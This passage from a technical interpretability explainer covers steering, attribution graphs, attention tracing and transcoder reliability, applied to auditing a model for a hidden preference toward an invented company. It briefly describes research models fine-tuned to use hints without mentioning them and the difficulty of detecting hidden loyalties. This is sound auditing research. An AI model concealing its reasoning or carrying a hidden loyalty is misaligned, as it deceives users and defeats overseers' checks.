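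Tam then added or subtracted the probe's direction, scaled to between 15% and 30% of the size of the residual stream, while the model completed 150 political prompts. When pushed to the left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of comprehensive insurance for every American. When pushed to the right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers". On the minimum wage, it cited a left-leaning institute when pushed left and a libertarian one when pushed right. It also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians, usually from the matching side.

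The direction also affected the model's answers to some questions that aren't openly political. When asked where to move in the US, the model suggested cities such as Portland and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right. Its advice on home energy hardly changed. The push sometimes failed on political prompts too. For example, the model completed "Repealing Obamacare would" with criticism of repeal whichever way it was pushed.

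Tam doesn't report how often the answers changed as intended or compare the direction with a random one of the same strength. The examples show only that later layers can turn this direction into partisan text. Testing whether the model's ordinary answers depend on the direction requires removing it, and those results were mixed. Without it, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally but still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that the bias may be spread through the model's weights, that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers may rebuild the signal.

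The probe also learned to detect who wrote a text, not whom the text favours. When Tam decomposed the direction with a sparse autoencoder, five of the ten highest-weighted features had recognisable themes, such as voting rights for Democrats and immigration enforcement for Republicans. Another responded to angry rhetoric from either party. The direction therefore seems to combine topics, slogans and style. A direction trained to separate Halden's texts from its competitors' could make a model write like Halden's marketing department, even if the model had never favoured Halden's bids.

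### What later training did to it

A follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), compared the chat model with the base model, which had only learned to predict text. Meta had turned the base model into the chat model using example answers, selection of the best answers and DPO, the preference training described earlier. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the other steps.

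On 84 prompts, the base model often took a side, while the chat model gave balanced summaries. Scores along the partisan direction ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the chat model. Tam trained the probe on the chat model, so the base model's scores can't be read as degrees of partisanship, but the chat model's narrower range is still informative.

The chat model's scores averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although its answers didn't lean right. Tam traced 0.114 of this to a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. Most of the features' contribution came from a single feature for formal, numbered text, a style that Republicans happened to use more in the tweets. A probe for approval of Halden could likewise measure formality instead, so a researcher should check which features produce its score.

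Tam concludes that training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's output without deleting it. The main evidence comes from adding individual features to the base and chat models. A feature for attacks on the Biden administration made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat model still described them neutrally. Tam also points out that the partisan score moved equally in both models, but this is guaranteed because adding the same vector always changes the score by the same amount.

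"Disconnected" is probably too strong, and it is safer to say that training made the chat model much less sensitive to these features. *The Amplifying Mirror* changed the same chat model's answers by pushing along the whole direction, so some connection must remain. The single features also moved the partisan score only about an eighth as far as the whole direction did at the same setting. Five features with clear political content were inactive on all 84 prompts in the chat model, but they were only occasionally active in the base model, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

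Training doesn't always make internal representations more neutral. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), which covers 29 models, found that training shifted the representation of disability toward lower chances of being hired and the representations of race and gender toward higher chances.

A chat model may give a balanced answer and still have a preference that another prompt could bring out. A researcher with access to both versions of the model could run the name-swap test on each. But if pushing a direction inside the model produces praise for Halden, that alone isn't evidence of a hidden loyalty, because any model that knows how people praise companies could probably be pushed into doing it.

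### Removing a bias by hiding the name

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, came closest to the procedure a study of Halden would need, because they followed a name-swap test with an internal intervention. They gave models real résumés with names that suggested the candidate was Black or White and male or female, and asked whether to interview the person. Instructions not to discriminate kept the gaps small until the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the employer's culture. Mistral Small 24B's interview rate was then 11 percentage points higher for Black candidates than for White ones.

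For each layer, Karvonen and Marks calculated the average difference in activity between the two groups on a separate set of artificial prompts. This gave a direction $\mathbf{u}$. They then moved every position's activity $\mathbf{v}$ to the midpoint $b$ between the groups along that direction:

$$\mathbf{v}'=\mathbf{v}-\left(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}-b\right)\mathbf{u}$$

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all four open models tested. It also worked when the résumé suggested race only through membership of a college's alumni group, in a comparison of historically Black colleges such as Howard with colleges such as Georgetown. The direction therefore tracks race whether a name or a description signals it. The test with aliases checks for a similar property in a pathway for Halden.

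But the direction carries information about race that isn't specific to the hiring bias, and the intervention works by preventing the rest of the model from using that information. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.1 to 3.7 points, but such a test would barely detect a decline in the model's ability to recognise race.

The same method would probably remove favouritism toward Halden whatever its cause, because the model could no longer easily identify the bidder. To learn the cause, the researcher has to leave the name recognisable and intervene on the features that connect it to "yes".

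## Choices between two options: what graphs with fixed attention miss

In many tests for favouritism, a model chooses between options. For example, Barzdukas and colleagues had Llama choose between two summaries, and Chu and Hou had models choose between two brands. This format is convenient because the answer can be a single letter, which gives researchers a logit to trace. But the choice may depend on which option the model attends to, and the basic attribution graph treats attention as fixed.

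### Why did the model attend to "Sally"?

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The basic graph shows a strong direct edge from features on the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this edge shows only that the model attended to "Sally", not why it attended there rather than to another word.

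An attention head works in two steps. It first computes a query vector from the current position $q$ and a key vector from each available position $k$, and multiplies them to get a score:

$$s(q,k)=\frac{(W_Q\,\mathbf{x}_q)\cdot(W_K\,\mathbf{x}_k)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream and $d$ is the length of the two vectors. A softmax, which also turns logits into probabilities, converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head then copies information from each position in proportion to its weight.

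The basic graph keeps the copying step but freezes the attention weights, so no edge can show what determined them. A feature that affects the answer only by directing attention has no path to the output, so pruning will remove it.

### From a history question to two companies

The same thing happens when the model has to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph attributes the answer "B" to features for the letter B and for text that follows "(b)". It leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is what we want to know.

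Suppose a prompt asks whether a town should accept bid (A) from Halden, the invented payroll company, or bid (B) from Merrow, an invented competitor. Say the model gives Halden's line an attention weight of 0.75 and Merrow's line 0.25, and each line adds 4 points to its own letter's logit per unit of attention.

| | Halden's line | Merrow's line |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Contribution to its letter's logit | 4 × 0.75 = 3 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 |

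"A" leads by 2 points, which means odds of about 7 to 1. The whole preference comes from the attention weights, but the graph shows only that the letter A promotes "A" more strongly than the letter B promotes "B". The graph may contain no path from Halden's name to the answer.

The usual intervention wouldn't reveal the mistake, because constrained patching also freezes attention. A researcher who suppressed Halden's features this way would see no change in the answer and might conclude that the name was irrelevant. The intervention has to let the model recompute its attention.

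If the researcher replaces Halden with another company and compares the two graphs, the letter features will be about as active in both, so nearly all of the change in the margin will come from their weights. This pattern is at least a sign that the researcher needs to trace attention.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues' remedy relies on the score being a product of two vectors. Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, where feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

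$$s(q,k)=\sum_i\sum_j a_i^{(q)}\,a_j^{(k)}\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_i^{T}W_Q^{T}W_K\mathbf{v}_j}{\sqrt{d}}+\text{terms with constants and errors}$$

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one pair of query and key features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same expression and points out that the fraction depends only on the weights of the model and the autoencoder, so it measures how strongly two features *could* attract attention if both were active. Some models rotate queries and keys according to position, which requires an adjustment.

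For Halden and Merrow, the calculation might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Query side | Key side | Halden's line | Merrow's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About to choose an option" | "Meets requirements" | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| "About to choose an option" | "Well-known supplier" | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "About to choose an option" | Features specific to Halden | 0.8 | 0 |
| Constant | "Company name" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
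| Errors | Errors | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total score | | 3.0 | 1.9 |

The difference of 1.1 makes the attention weight on Halden's line about three times Merrow's, since $e^{1.1}\approx 3$. Features specific to Halden account for 0.8 of that difference and fame accounts for 0.2. This would justify running the tests for a dedicated pathway on the Halden features. The basic graph would not have shown any of these features.

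With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions. In a model with 1,000 heads and a 200-token prompt, explaining the attention from the last position alone would involve two billion terms, so the researcher has to know which heads matter before looking at feature pairs.

Kamath and colleagues find them by calculating a head loading, the amount that each head $h$ contributes to an edge between source feature $s$ and target feature $t$:

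$$a_s\,a_t\left(\mathbf{v}_t^{T}O_hV_h\mathbf{v}_s\right)\cdot\text{attention}_h(p_s,p_t)$$

The matrices $V_h$ and $O_h$ describe what the head copies, and the last factor is its attention weight from the target's position $p_t$ to the source's position $p_s$. This calculation is impractical in the basic graph, where an edge can span many layers. With 20 heads per layer, a signal crossing five layers could take any of about four million routes, because it can pass through any one head in each layer or skip the layer. Kamath and colleagues therefore put features in the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers, so each route contains at most one head. However, effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, which makes the graph more specific to its prompt.

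### What the pairs revealed

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that carry "Sally" to the answer look both for any name and for names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by attending from first names to titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in the later heads' key computation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

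They had to do this in 3% to 10% of all heads. Freezing the attention of the other heads reduced the number needed by more than half, so they suspect that later heads compensate when one head stops attending. For Halden, a small effect from changing one head would therefore be weak evidence that the head doesn't matter.

On the World War II question, "correct answer" features are active on 1945. The heads that select the answer generally tend to attend to these features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the features on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that the results supported their account.

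A model can also represent one option as better and still choose the other. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary work on 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers correctly. Adding a statement about the user's intentions made the model choose the wrong option about half the time. In most cases the "correct answer" features were still more active on the right option, but other pairs of features reduced the attention to that option. Even if a researcher found that the model represents Merrow's bid as better, attention could still favour Halden's.

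### What remains unexplained

Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. They also left out the effect of word order. A position's attention score only partly explains how much attention it receives, because the softmax also depends on the scores at other positions. Those scores are available, but a person has to search them for the ones that matter.

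Competition between keys for attention could matter for favouritism. A head could implement the rule "attend to Halden if it is present, otherwise to the best bid" just by giving Halden's key a higher score. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) warns that studying one pair of positions at a time hides such rules.

They also examined one of the heads that select multiple-choice answers more closely. None of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. In general, it seems to match content that the model has marked as relevant with a position where the model is about to produce that content. If this head carried the preference for Halden, it would be wrong to call it a Halden head, because the marking, not the head, would be specific to Halden.

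A few examples may not show how general a pathway is. One attention head links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and its feature pairs suggested that it does this for any year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested every year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Likewise, feature pairs from a handful of company names can't replace a test on many controls.

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* gives a reason to doubt that "correct answer" features are the main mechanism. If the question comes after the options, the model can't determine which option is correct while it processes them. Yet Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 91.8% of easy science questions correctly in that order, compared with 98.6% in the usual order, and nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the answer in both orders. I find the overlap between heads less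 convincing than the argument about order. If these heads select whatever the model has marked as relevant, as the head in Claude seems to, they could serve more than one mechanism, a possibility the post acknowledges.

The argument about order does apply to comparisons between companies. When the model processes Halden's bid in option A, Merrow's bid is still to come, so the model can't yet have marked Halden's as the better one. A preference already present at option A must come from something else, such as Halden's name or the quality of its bid considered alone.

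### Tracing attention without training new features

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) deal with competition more directly in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They split each head's query–key calculation into separate directions and estimate how much each earlier component raises the actual attention weight by writing in each direction. They then remove the largest contributions one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. A contribution that raises every position's score equally doesn't count, because the softmax cancels it.

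The method needs only one run of the model and no autoencoder. On sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something, its graphs for Gemma-2-2B averaged 87 nodes and 215 edges, down from 688 and 7,086 with an earlier version. But the contributions are harder to interpret than features. Only 31% of Gemma's contributions had a description that passed a statistical test, compared with 63% in the much smaller GPT-2. The GPT-2 graphs also depended heavily on the order of the names, so a researcher comparing Halden with Merrow should build graphs for both orders.

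### Anchoring: a multiple-choice bias traced inside models

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced anchoring bias, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it, in multiple-choice answers without freezing attention. They gave four Qwen and Llama models 100 questions with nine numerical options each. Each question followed a sentence that mentioned a slot machine and a low or high number. In the control prompts, they replaced this number with a string of Xs of the same token length. They also rotated the order of the options.

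They measured the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that matched the irrelevant number. The number lowered this margin in every model, by an average of 0.12 to 7.10 points. To find the cause, they ranked the model's components, and separately the connections between them, by their estimated effect on the margin. They then ran the control prompt but kept its activity only in a chosen circuit $C$, taking everything else from the prompt with the number. The circuit's score is the share of the gap that it preserves:

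$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(\text{all})-m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(\emptyset)$ is the margin when nothing from the control run remains. Averaged over circuit sizes, the best method for connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, and the equivalent method for whole components scored 0.60 to 0.71. This suggests that the bias depends on particular routes more than on a few "biased" components. But the average gives most weight to large circuits. With 5% of connections, the circuit for low numbers in the chat version of Llama preserved only 41% of the gap.

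Circuits for low and high numbers shared about two thirds of their top connections, and each worked almost as well for the other kind of number, so the models seem to use much the same route for both. A researcher could run a similar test with companies by finding a circuit on prompts that include Halden and testing it on prompts that compare two controls. If the circuit works equally well there, Halden probably has no separate route. The information passing through the shared route could still be specific to Halden, but this method can't show that because it doesn't divide activity into features.

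Owusu and colleagues used nine options because results were unstable with fewer. The table shows the share of questions where the low number lowered the model's estimate and the high number raised it.

| Model | 2 options | 3 options | 5 options | 9 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27% | 55% | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat version | 2% | 12% | 40% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 86% | 76% | 85% |
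| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 38% | 40% | 42% | 58% |

With two options, the average effect in Qwen's chat version was even the opposite of what was expected for both numbers. Company names may behave differently from numbers, but a tester who finds favouritism with two options should check that it also appears with a longer list before tracing it.

### Choosing a prompt to trace

The simplest solution is to avoid the comparison by asking about Halden's bid and each control's bid separately, as in the original payroll test, and tracing the margin between "yes" and "no". The model then has no other company to attend to, so the basic graph is more likely to show how the name affects the answer.

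The answer to a yes-or-no question can still depend on attention. When Kamath and colleagues asked Claude whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red, the features on "banana" didn't clearly explain why the answers differed. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another group did when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A model might use a similar mechanism to check whether a bid meets the requirements. If most of Halden's asymmetry comes from changes in attention weights, the researcher should trace attention even for a yes-or-no question.

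Judging companies separately also won't work if the favouritism appears only in comparisons, as it might when a familiar name acts as a tiebreaker. The researcher then has to keep both options in the prompt and use a graph that includes attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that builds such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The tool replaces the attention layers with sparse units and lists the feature pairs that make each unit attend where it does. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed these units in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. For a larger model, the researcher would probably have to train the replacement layers or use Franco and colleagues' method.

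Asking for the company's name instead of a letter removes the step that links each company to its letter, but we would still need to trace attention. The basic graph would then show "Halden" in the list promoting "Halden" in the answer, which is the same problem as in the Aunt Sally example.

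## How reliable a trace is and what it costs

An attribution graph can mislead because it freezes attention and because it describes a transcoder's approximation of the model. That approximation is much more accurate on some prompts than on others, and some of its errors are especially likely to affect a single company's name.

### What the 2025 figures measure

Ameisen and colleagues tested their transcoders in several ways.

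| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Test prompts where the replacement model's top token matches that of the 18-layer model | 50% |
| Error in reproducing the 18-layer model's MLP outputs | 11.5% |
| The same error for Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Rank correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of switching it off | 0.72 |
| Cosine similarity between predicted and real effects, one layer after a change | about 0.8 |

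The 50% figure comes from the hardest test, which uses the replacement model without error terms. Ameisen and colleagues also left out easy prompts, keeping only those where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. An attribution graph includes the error terms, so the figure doesn't mean half of all graphs are wrong.

The match can be far better on other prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original on 98.7% of tokens on the study's own prompts. A researcher studying Halden, the invented payroll company, should therefore measure the match on the payroll prompts rather than rely on either figure.

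To get the correlation of 0.72, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how much later features changed. They compared the sizes of the effects but not their signs. The result suggests that graphs are fairly good at showing which features affect which, but it isn't evidence that they correctly show whether a feature helps or hurts Halden.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two changes, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated ones. If the changes $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are equally large, a similarity of 0.8 puts them about 37 degrees apart, and the squared error is

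$$\frac{\|\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{a}\|^2}=2-2\times 0.8=0.4$$

This agrees with the error of about 0.4 that Ameisen and colleagues measured. Over further layers, the predicted direction gradually becomes less accurate, and the predicted size can be very wrong. A graph is therefore a reasonable guide to which features to suppress, but a poor basis for predicting the exact effect, such as a fall of 1.4 in Halden's margin.

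### Error nodes in practice

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the features explain. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs through features all the way back to the words of the prompt. The completeness score gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs come mostly from features, even if the path reaches an error node further back. On one prompt, a graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders.

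Pruning removes more of the explanation. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and stricter pruning left 27 nodes and 0.58.

Error nodes sometimes hide what the researcher wants to know. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a prompt that used scrambled letters and odd capitals to disguise a request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

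Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, and the examples they published are the successes. The rate may be lower for studies of favouritism, which need usable graphs for at least two names.

### What later work has changed

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still gives the best-known figure, a match of about 50% for full replacement, probably repeating the 2025 result. Public tools now produce fairly complete graphs for small models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are higher than the scores above, but the models and prompts differ, so the higher scores don't show that the method has improved.

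More importantly, researchers now have better evidence of how a transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs without working the way the model does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that comparing outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same output. Intervening on the real model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because researchers are still manipulating the transcoder's features.

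*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders to test how much of a transcoder corresponds to something in the model. It found that many features closely match a single neuron, and that in late layers these "neuron features" account for over half of all feature activity.

They then trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, starting each member of a pair from a different random point. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in the second transcoder. With a million features, only about 22,000 did, or 2%. Roughly half or more of the features that reappeared were neuron features.

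Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared Jacobians, which describe how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the real layer's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone scored about the same, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. Those other features help reproduce the layer's output, but they don't seem to respond to changes as the layer does.

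This makes it risky to base a conclusion on one "Halden" feature from one transcoder. However, the evidence covers only small changes and per-layer transcoders, and doesn't show what happens when a researcher suppresses a feature completely.

The way a researcher chooses features also affects the conclusions. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often plans a rhyme, with features for the rhyming word active at the line break before it writes the line. In small open models, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reproduced the effect of intervening at the line break, but not the features for the planned word. Selecting features by the words they promote yielded features close to the output, whereas attribution yielded planning features, and the two sets supported different conclusions. A researcher should therefore find candidates by tracing Halden's margin rather than by searching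 for features that promote the word "Halden".

### Errors that matter for one entity

Each of the errors in this table tends to push the conclusion in a particular direction.

| Error | Likely false conclusion | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The entity has no feature | Diffuse association | Measure how much of the asymmetry comes from error nodes at the name |
| Splitting: the entity has many narrow features | Diffuse association | Group the features and repeat the tests on the group |
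| Absorption: the entity's feature takes over a general feature's role | Dedicated pathway | Compare what the two features write to the residual stream |
| The transcoder learns a feature the model lacks | Dedicated pathway | Retrain it from another starting point and on less repetitive text |
| A cross-layer feature merges several steps | Dedicated pathway | Build a second graph with per-layer transcoders |
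| The transcoder predates fine-tuning | Diffuse association | Train a transcoder on the difference between the two versions |

### A rare name without a feature

A transcoder has a limited number of features, so it can't have one for every company the model has some information about. If it has no Halden feature, much of what the model does with the name ends up in error nodes. The error nodes feed into general features such as "reliable supplier" and "say yes", which are the only labelled parts of the route. The graph then appears to show a diffuse association, even if the model has a pathway used only for Halden.

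Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiment with 1,500 two-token phrases gives some idea of how common such gaps are. For each phrase, they looked for the best feature and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases. For the rest, even the best feature responded most strongly to something else. Many company names are two-token phrases, and obscure ones probably have a matching feature less often than phrases from ordinary web text.

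A missing feature is also ambiguous. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether Claude hadn't planned the rhyme or the transcoder lacked a feature for the planned word.

### Splitting and absorption

Splitting happens when a transcoder learns several narrow features for what a researcher would consider one concept. It might learn one feature for Halden in tenders, another for Halden in news stories and another for Halden in job advertisements. If one pathway in the model favours Halden in all three tasks, the graphs will show different features each time, and the pathway will fail the test of recurring across tasks. Lindsey and colleagues warn that, because of splitting, they can identify only a lower bound on the amount of generalisation.

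Grouping the narrow features by hand helps, as long as the researcher doesn't group them too loosely. A smaller transcoder needs less grouping but explains less of the model.

Absorption is harder to notice. A specific feature takes over part of a general feature's job, leaving a hole in the general one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being a well-known supplier adds 0.6 to the margin of any famous company, and that something specific to Halden adds another 0.1. After absorption, the contributions could look like this:

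| Feature | Halden | Famous control |
|---|---|---|
| "Well-known supplier" | 0 | 0.6 |
| "Halden" | 0.7 | 0 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Halden's advantage over the control is only 0.1, so it would be a mistake to treat the Halden feature as strong evidence of a dedicated pathway, even though the feature contributes 0.7 and responds to no other company. The suppression test described earlier could expose this mistake, because removing the feature would push Halden's margin well below the control's.

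Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't see splitting or absorption in their transcoders under ordinary training, but some changes to the training produced both. A researcher therefore has to check for these problems in each transcoder they use.

### Features and shortcuts the model doesn't have

A transcoder can also learn an entity feature when the model has none. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a tiny model that outputs the absolute value of each number it receives. A transcoder trained on varied inputs recovered the correct method. When Olah made one input 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that input alone, although the model treats it like any other.

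The extra feature helps the transcoder because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than several. In the toy model, the strength of this effect depended on the amount of repetition and the size of the penalty on active features. The transcoder might learn a Halden feature for the same reason if its training text contained thousands of copies of a Halden press release. Penalising differences between the transcoder's and the model's Jacobians removed the false feature in Olah's example, but he presents this as a preliminary result.

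Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps in a model's computation, which can make a general route look specific. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a two-layer model that checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, then checks whether both are true. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features, because it had replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table in the first layer.

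The training penalty encourages this. If a feature writes a vector of length $r$ to each of $N$ layers, the penalty depends on the length of all these vectors joined together:

$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2+\cdots+r^2}=r\sqrt{N}$$

A feature that writes to nine layers incurs only three times the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, before the tanh function reduces the penalty further. Nine separate features would incur nine times the penalty.

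Lange and colleagues also compared graphs of Gemma-2-2B completing a well-known software licence with the word "sell". In the graph made with per-layer transcoders, general features for present-tense verbs and for words about selling combined to produce the word, perhaps with some memorisation. In the graph made with a cross-layer transcoder, the paths led almost straight back to the first two layers, which suggested that the model had memorised the whole phrase. Nobody knows which explanation is correct, so the per-layer graph may be the misleading one.

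The same difference would matter a great deal for Halden, because a cross-layer graph might show only "Halden" leading to "yes" even if the model goes from "Halden" to "well-known supplier" to "yes". A dedicated pathway is much more credible if it also appears in a per-layer graph, although per-layer graphs generally leave more unexplained.

### What fine-tuning adds

Training a transcoder is expensive, so researchers often use one trained on an earlier version of the model. This is a problem if fine-tuning introduced the favouritism. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The model scored 98% with hints and 38% without. They then applied transcoders trained on the original model and looked for places where the reconstruction failed.

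The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23, so an old transcoder can help locate new computation. But the hint-specific signal was only about a tenth the size of the total change from fine-tuning, and the transcoders couldn't separate it from harmless changes in format. The new computation behind a loyalty would also sit partly in error nodes, and the labelled part of the graph would mainly show the general features it feeds into. Friedman and Song's edited models had the same problem, and much less of the influence ran through features.

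Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) offer a better approach in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* when both the original and fine-tuned models are available. They keep each of the original model's MLPs and train a small transcoder, called an adapter, to reproduce only what fine-tuning changed. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason at length.

| Model compared with the fine-tuned one | Different top token |
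|---|---|
| Original model | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuned model with the original MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, plus an adapter with 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% |
| The same, plus an adapter with 10 active features per token | 9.2% |

Hu and colleagues then used attribution graphs to study why the fine-tuned model writes words such as "wait". They traced this to about 5,600 features, 2.5% of the adapter's total. Removing these features more than halved the length of the model's responses without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. A researcher could use the same method to look for features that carry a preference for Halden.

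An adapter can create the opposite error, making a loyalty look more self-contained than it is. This could happen if the loyalty also relies on older, general features, because the adapter doesn't break the original model's computation into features. The hesitation in Hu and colleagues' model depended largely on such existing computation. Finding a Halden feature in an adapter also wouldn't be enough to establish a loyalty. Only about 9% of the features in Hu and colleagues' adapter seemed directly related to distinctive reasoning behaviour, although the fine-tuning was meant to teach reasoning.

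### Tools, computing time and weights

Hanna and colleagues tested *circuit-tracer* on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. A free Google Colab session is enough for the smallest cases. Users can also build graphs on the Neuronpedia website without programming.

Hanna and colleagues' tool also needs a transcoder for the model. Its documentation now lists per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma-3 models up to 27 billion. Cross-layer transcoders are available for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. For other models, the researcher may have to train one.

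| Model | Features | Training text | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 million | 300 million tokens | 136 H100-hours |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion tokens | about 210 H100-hours |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion tokens | about 3,844 H100-hours |

The first row is an actual run by Draye and colleagues, which took 17 hours on eight H100 data-centre GPUs and needed about 4 TB of storage for the model's recorded activity, or 20 TB without compression. The two Gemma rows are estimates by Ameisen and colleagues. The larger Gemma model has 4.5 times as many parameters but needs 18 times as much computing, because its transcoder has more features and trains on more text.

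All of this requires the model's weights, so an outsider can't build these graphs for a closed commercial model without the developer's help. The developer also has the earlier versions of the model that an adapter needs. Anthropic used about 16 billion tokens to train its transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues warn that even with full access, finding nothing should barely reduce an auditor's suspicion.

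A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an auditor gives a 10% chance to a dedicated pathway for Halden, that a graph would reveal a real one a quarter of the time, and that it never gives a false alarm. After a graph that reveals nothing, the probability is

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.75}{0.1\times 0.75+0.9}\approx 7.7\%$$

More graphs would lower it further, but by less than this formula suggests if they all fail for the same reason, such as a missing Halden feature.

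### A budget for one audit

Reading the graphs takes much longer than computing them. Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, an experienced person can sometimes see the key mechanism within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours. Testing that picture takes longer. In late 2025, Hanna and colleagues still called labelling and grouping features "highly manual". *ADAG* (2026) describes graphs automatically, which could eventually reduce the work.

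An audit needs several tasks, because a dedicated pathway has to recur. If each task has a one in four chance of giving a useful graph, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least two useful graphs from $n$ tasks is

$$1-0.75^n-n\times 0.25\times 0.75^{n-1}$$

This is 26% with four tasks and 84% with twelve, so it makes sense to start with about a dozen tasks and study the four most promising in depth. The budget below is an estimate for a small open model that already has public transcoders, with Halden and nineteen controls.

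| Step | Researcher hours | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Name-swap tests on 12 tasks | 24 | 5 |
| A half-hour look at Halden's graph for each task | 6 | 1 |
| Full reading of 12 graphs: Halden and two controls on four tasks | 12–24 | 1 |
| Suppression and transplants, with random sets for comparison | 32 | 20 |
| Automated checks of the chosen features on the other 17 controls | 8 | 5 |
| Repeating the main results with another transcoder | 12 | 5 |
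| Total | 94–106 | 37 |

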